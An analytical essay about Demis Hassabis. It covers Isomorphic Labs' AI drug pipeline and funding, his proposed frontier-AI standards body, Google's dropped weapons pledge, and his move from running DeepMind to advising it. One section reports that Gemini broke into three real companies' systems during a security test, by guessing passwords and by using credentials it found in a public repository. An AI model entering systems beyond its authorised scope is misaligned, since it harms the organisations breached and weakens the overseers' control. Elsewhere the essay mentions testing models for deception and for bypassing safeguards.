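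The second target has become vaguer as the date approaches. In April 2026 Jaderberg said "We're gearing up to go into the clinic" but gave no date, according to *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*. In mid-May Quartz still gave the end of 2026 as the aim, but later that month Hassabis declined to give Fortune (2026) a timeline. On 17 November he again declined to update the target, but said that regulatory submissions were on track and that there would be more to announce in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn from Sequoia and Greenoaks for AI drug design* (2026). That day, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" and said it was driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials".

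Pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* confirms that no Isomorphic drug had entered human trials by then. There was still no sign of a first trial by early December. One could begin before the end of the year, but Hassabis's mention of 2027 makes that unlikely. Delays of a year or so are common in drug development, but this one is more awkward than most because the company's main selling point is speed.

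Investors still seem willing to fund Isomorphic. It raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on 17 November 2026, for a total of $7.7 billion and an estimated value of $50 billion. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that its two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotechnology that year. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company had more than 20 programmes under way and was trying to build a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year". At $2.6 billion per drug, $7.7 billion would pay for about three. Isomorphic told Fortune in 2025 that it eventually planned to license drugs to other companies after early trials. That would reduce its own costs, but someone would still have to pay for the later trials.

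The deals with drug companies are better evidence than the funding, because the partners can see results that the public can't. But the large sums usually quoted for the deals depend mostly on future success. Pharmaceutical Technology valued the 2024 deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis at $1.7 billion and $1.2 billion. The two companies paid $45 million and $37.5 million of that upfront, or about 3%. Novartis's decision a year later to double its number of programmes to six is more encouraging. Johnson & Johnson signed up in January 2026, and in November MSD, known in America as Merck, agreed to work with Isomorphic on one cancer target.

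The MSD deal also suggests that better algorithms aren't enough. In November 2024 Hassabis said there was "still a lot of juice to be squeezed" from existing data, and Isomorphic's strategy was to improve algorithms rather than build laboratories. MSD will now supply some of its private data. George Addona, MSD's head of discovery, said that success with AI depended on "close coordination of wet-lab and dry-lab functions" (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*).

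### AI-designed drugs from other companies

Insilico's rentosertib best tests the idea of AI drug discovery. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is usually fatal. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it. After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, the company ran a phase 2a trial in China with 71 patients. The researchers randomly assigned the patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual treatment, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

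*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo. This is promising because the disease normally makes lung capacity decline. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could have moved the averages a lot, and the trial lasted only 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that progresses over years. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial in September 2026. That trial will compare it with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, with the main results due around October 2029.

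Zasocitinib is further along, but it is a weaker example of AI design. It had very strong results in two phase 3 trials, in which 69–71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. Nimbus found the compound by assessing more than 13,000 candidates with a combination of physics-based simulation and machine learning, and later passed the drug to the Japanese company Takeda. The target, a protein called TYK2, was already known. Nimbus's research president said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use". Many journalists will probably still use it if the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027.

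Generate Biomedicines, an American company, is testing an antibody for severe asthma in two phase 3 trials, each of which aims to enrol 786 people. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. The main results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029.

Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, but the drug didn't get beyond an early trial. AIAIAI.FYI lists one AI drug that its developer dropped in phase 1 and another that failed in phase 2a.

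### Whether the molecule is the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that the drug industry's main problem is drugs failing in people, which better structures and molecules do little to prevent. On his personal website, Dubach calls this the "Phase II wall". He cites a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which at least 80% of AI-discovered drugs got through phase 1, compared with the FDA's usual 70%. Bilodeau also reports better results in phase 1, but warns that the advantage may not last in later trials.

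It might not, because phases 1 and 2 test different things. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, which depends heavily on the molecule, and AI is getting good at designing molecules. In phase 2, researchers begin to find out whether acting on the target helps patients. If they chose the wrong target, even a perfect molecule will fail. If every AI-designed drug passed phase 1, overall success would rise from 6–7% to only 8–10% at the FDA's rates for the other two phases. Doubling the phase 2 rate instead would raise overall success to around 13%.

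Isomorphic gave a partial answer in 2025, when it told Fortune that it wanted to raise drugs' chance of success as well as design them faster. Better design could help where the molecule itself is the bottleneck. Some drugs fail in phase 2 because patients can't tolerate a dose high enough to work, and a molecule that binds tightly to its target and to little else should help with that. AI could also make useful drugs for targets that researchers already trust but have never managed to hit.

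Isomorphic's other answer largely accepts the criticism. The company plans to spend part of the $5 billion on studying the biology of disease with partners and on running clinical trials. Its plan for hundreds of drugs a year would also make a low success rate less of a problem. If Isomorphic put 200 drugs a year into trials and 6–7% succeeded, it would still have 12 to 14 successful drugs. But each of the 200 would need volunteers, doctors and money, so trials would become an even tighter bottleneck.

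For now the sceptics have the stronger case, because there is hardly any evidence that AI improves a drug's chances of success in phase 2 and 3 trials. Rentosertib could provide some, since AI chose its target. Drug companies seem to expect slower change. Chris Boshoff of Pfizer describes AI as spreading quietly through drug development rather than revolutionising it overnight, according to a digest by Newsroom America.

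In November 2024 Hassabis told a Financial Times conference that his dream was a "virtual cell", a simulation in which researchers could presumably see what blocking a protein does before they try it in a patient. This might help more than any other tool with choosing targets, but he thought it was "maybe ten years away". That would be about 2034, only a year before the date that CBS News' paraphrase implies for the end of disease, and far too late for most of the drugs it inspired to get through trials by then.

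## The call for caution

Hassabis has described the dangers of AI in much the same way since 2024, but his proposals for addressing them have become more specific. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body that would test the most advanced models and could coordinate a slowdown among the companies building them. Google's conduct is harder to reconcile with his warnings. It dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and he defended that decision. In August 2026 he gave up the job in which he could most easily have acted on his own advice.

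### Misuse and loss of control

In an April 2025 interview with TIME, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis separated the two dangers he had raised on the day of the prize. The first is misuse by anyone from individuals to "rogue nations". A system that can find cures could find toxins if someone reversed its goal. The second is the systems themselves as they become more autonomous. Their makers would have to understand what the systems were doing and build guardrails that even a self-improving system couldn't move.

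These problems need different remedies. Keeping a model secret makes it harder to misuse, but doesn't help its makers control it. In July 2026 Hassabis warned that open-source models, which anyone can download, could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He stressed that the major labs' future models would be dangerous too.

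In May 2023 Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 10 October 2024 Hassabis called his view "more moderate" than Hinton's. He still accepted that catastrophe was possible, but he seems mainly to have been more confident than Hinton that people would prevent it.

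Hassabis has not put a number on the risk. He told Perrigo that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagreed about whether advanced systems would deceive people and seek power. He concluded that the right answer was somewhere in the middle and that nobody knew enough to quantify the risk. The second conclusion is sounder, because disagreement among experts justifies uncertainty without giving much reason to expect the truth to lie halfway between their views.

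Hassabis also made his confidence conditional on "enough time and effort", as he had told Nawaz and Merchant. A month later, in *AI will help us understand very fabric of reality*, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) asked for "enough time and care". But in July 2026, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that people would succeed "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and that "we aren't doing that". He still recommended "cautious optimism", and had called himself "a cautious optimist" at Stanford that May. By his own reasoning, though, he had less cause for optimism than in 2024, because he also thought AGI was much closer.

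### What he wants governments to do

On 7 December 2024, at a news conference in Stockholm before the Nobel ceremony, Hassabis said that regulating AI was very important but hard to get right because the technology was moving so fast. He recommended "fast and nimble regulations" that built on existing rules in fields such as healthcare and transport. Dawn (2024), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that he and Hinton wanted "strong" regulation, but that was the newspaper's word, and Hassabis's quoted remarks are milder.

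By April 2025 Hassabis was asking for international standards on how developers build AI systems, what goals they give them and how people use them. At Stanford he called for "smart regulation" that could adapt quickly. He said that rules from two years earlier would already be "ancient history" and that leading scientists couldn't agree on even a short list of checks.

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis turned this into a plan for a body similar to FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers with industry money and government oversight. The new body would set benchmarks for deciding which AI models count as "Frontier-class". The rules could apply to such models from any country, whether open or closed, and would exempt weaker ones. At first, labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in areas such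 as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to bypass its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

The plan came after the American government froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June with an export-control order. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call". He wanted the new body to start work before the end of 2026 and said that the Trump administration's response had been "very positive". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a tougher agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

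葉 (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* that industry analysts disagreed about the plan. One at the research firm Gartner said that self-regulation couldn't work because companies have to put their shareholders first. Another, at Greyhound Research, thought that other countries would distrust American tests focused on national security, and that such tests might neglect privacy and reliability. A software company's strategist expected the standards to reflect the interests of the companies they governed, but still preferred adopting imperfect standards quickly to waiting for perfect ones.

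Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the board, and he wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests. These measures only partly address the concern about independence, because most of the money would probably come from industry and the labs would help design the first tests. One supporter in 葉's report suggested the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a better precedent than FINRA. American nuclear companies have used the institute to review one another's plants since the Three Mile Island accident. A disaster at one plant could turn the public against the whole industry, so each company has a selfish reason to want its competitors to be careful. AI labs may be in a similar position.

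In October 2026 Hassabis sounded more wary of legislation. According to 澎湃新闻, he told The Wall Street Journal that rushing to legislate before people understood the technology would almost inevitably produce the wrong regulation, which would be worse than none.

This is mostly consistent with what he had said before. Since Stockholm he has wanted rules that change quickly, and his July plan makes the tests compulsory only after they have been shown to work. But in May he said that progress was outpacing understanding, and by October he expected AGI in two to three years. If governments wait until they understand the technology, binding rules could well come after AGI. Bad rules do the most harm when they are hard to change, and a body that revised its tests every few months, as he proposes, could correct its mistakes fairly easily. His own plan is therefore a good answer to his October objection.

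The larger change is that the 2026 plan starts with the United States, in the hope that other countries will follow, whereas in 2025 he emphasised international standards. This is probably a concession to what he thinks is achievable.

### The weapons pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis got it to promise never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, Perrigo writes. In 2018 Google also pledged publicly not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, two months after Hinton warned of an arms race in autonomous weapons at the Stockholm news conference. By February, Google was already selling its services, including DeepMind's AI, to the American and Israeli militaries.

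Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he replied. He said that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, and that Google needed to work with governments. He pointed out that anyone could now use open-source models for anything. Google's specialised work would be in areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had "a moral duty" to help.

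The argument about geopolitics is reasonable, and someone very worried about AI could accept it. The argument about open models is weaker. If an army can download a similar model anyway, Google achieves less by refusing to supply one, but that doesn't justify building something the army couldn't get elsewhere.

Hassabis was least convincing when he said "Nothing's changed about our principles". He reasoned that Google still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. But a ban on weapons applies however large the benefits seem, while this test lets Google judge each case, sometimes with a contract at stake. His point that the world had become more dangerous is a reason to change the principle, yet he denied that Google had changed it.

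The dispute continued after that interview. In April 2026 Google made a deal that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

### Racing while warning about the race

At Stanford, Hassabis described the competition between AI labs as a prisoners' dilemma. A lab that takes longer to make its model safe loses ground to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to hurry even if all of them would rather go slower together. He called the result a "race to the bottom" and said it had to change urgently. He said that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer.

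Hassabis was running one of the leading competitors at the time, so critics could accuse him of hypocrisy. The prisoners' dilemma is a fair defence, because rivals would probably have carried on if Google had stopped alone. But every lab can use that defence, and it can excuse almost anything. A better test of his sincerity is whether he supports rules that would bind Google, as the compulsory stage of his July plan would.

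The voluntary stage does not resolve the dilemma. A lab in a hurry could refuse to take part, or hand over its model the day before release, since "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. Hassabis told Axios that labs would see testing as a mark of prestige, but that seems a weak incentive in what he called probably the most ferocious competitive environment there has ever been.

### The Gemini incidents

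On 18 September 2026 Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three real companies' systems during tests in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that an outside firm, Irregular, had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company's software in a "capture the flag" exercise. Irregular had left internet access on by mistake, and the fictional company shared its name with a real one. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it used login details it found in a public repository to enter protected systems.

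Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. It reportedly took no information, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributed the break-ins to human error. Nobody was trying to misuse the model, so the break-ins are closer to Hassabis's second danger, loss of control, though a mild case. It is reassuring that Gemini stopped, but the physical and technical barriers had already failed by then, leaving only the model's own judgement.

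Critics also objected to Google's silence. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accused it in the headline of keeping the matter "quiet for months". Irregular says it notified the labs in late July, so Google may have known for only seven or eight weeks. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents over the summer, and Google confirmed its own only after The Wall Street Journal reported them. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with the testing firm on changes to its procedures, but her published remarks don't explain the delay.

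The incidents also matter for Hassabis's July plan, which depends on extensive testing of this kind, some of it by outside auditors. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A standards body could help them agree. But Hassabis didn't propose in his essay that labs be required to report accidents during testing.

### From running DeepMind to advising it

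Google announced on 5 August 2026 that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, three weeks after he published his plan. (澎湃新闻 was still calling him DeepMind's chief executive in October.) Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, would take over Gemini and frontier research. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai. Hassabis advises them both and still runs Isomorphic.

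Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. He stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind at a bad time for Google. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late and that several senior researchers had left, including John Jumper, who went to Anthropic. Google did not attribute the change to the delays.

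As chief executive, Hassabis could presumably have held back a Gemini release or moved researchers onto safety work, though he too answered to Pichai. Neither man mentioned in his message any power to block a release in the new role. Axios reported that some employees saw the change as a further loss of influence for DeepMind, partly because Kavukcuoglu is only a senior vice president. Hassabis may have given up less than the titles suggest, since he wrote that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had been in charge of Gemini "for a while".

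Hassabis now has more time to persuade governments and rival labs, whose support his standards body and any coordinated slowdown would need. But if other labs agreed to hold back their models, he could no longer commit DeepMind to doing the same without Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, and Pichai told staff in a message that day, "We have to accelerate all this work".
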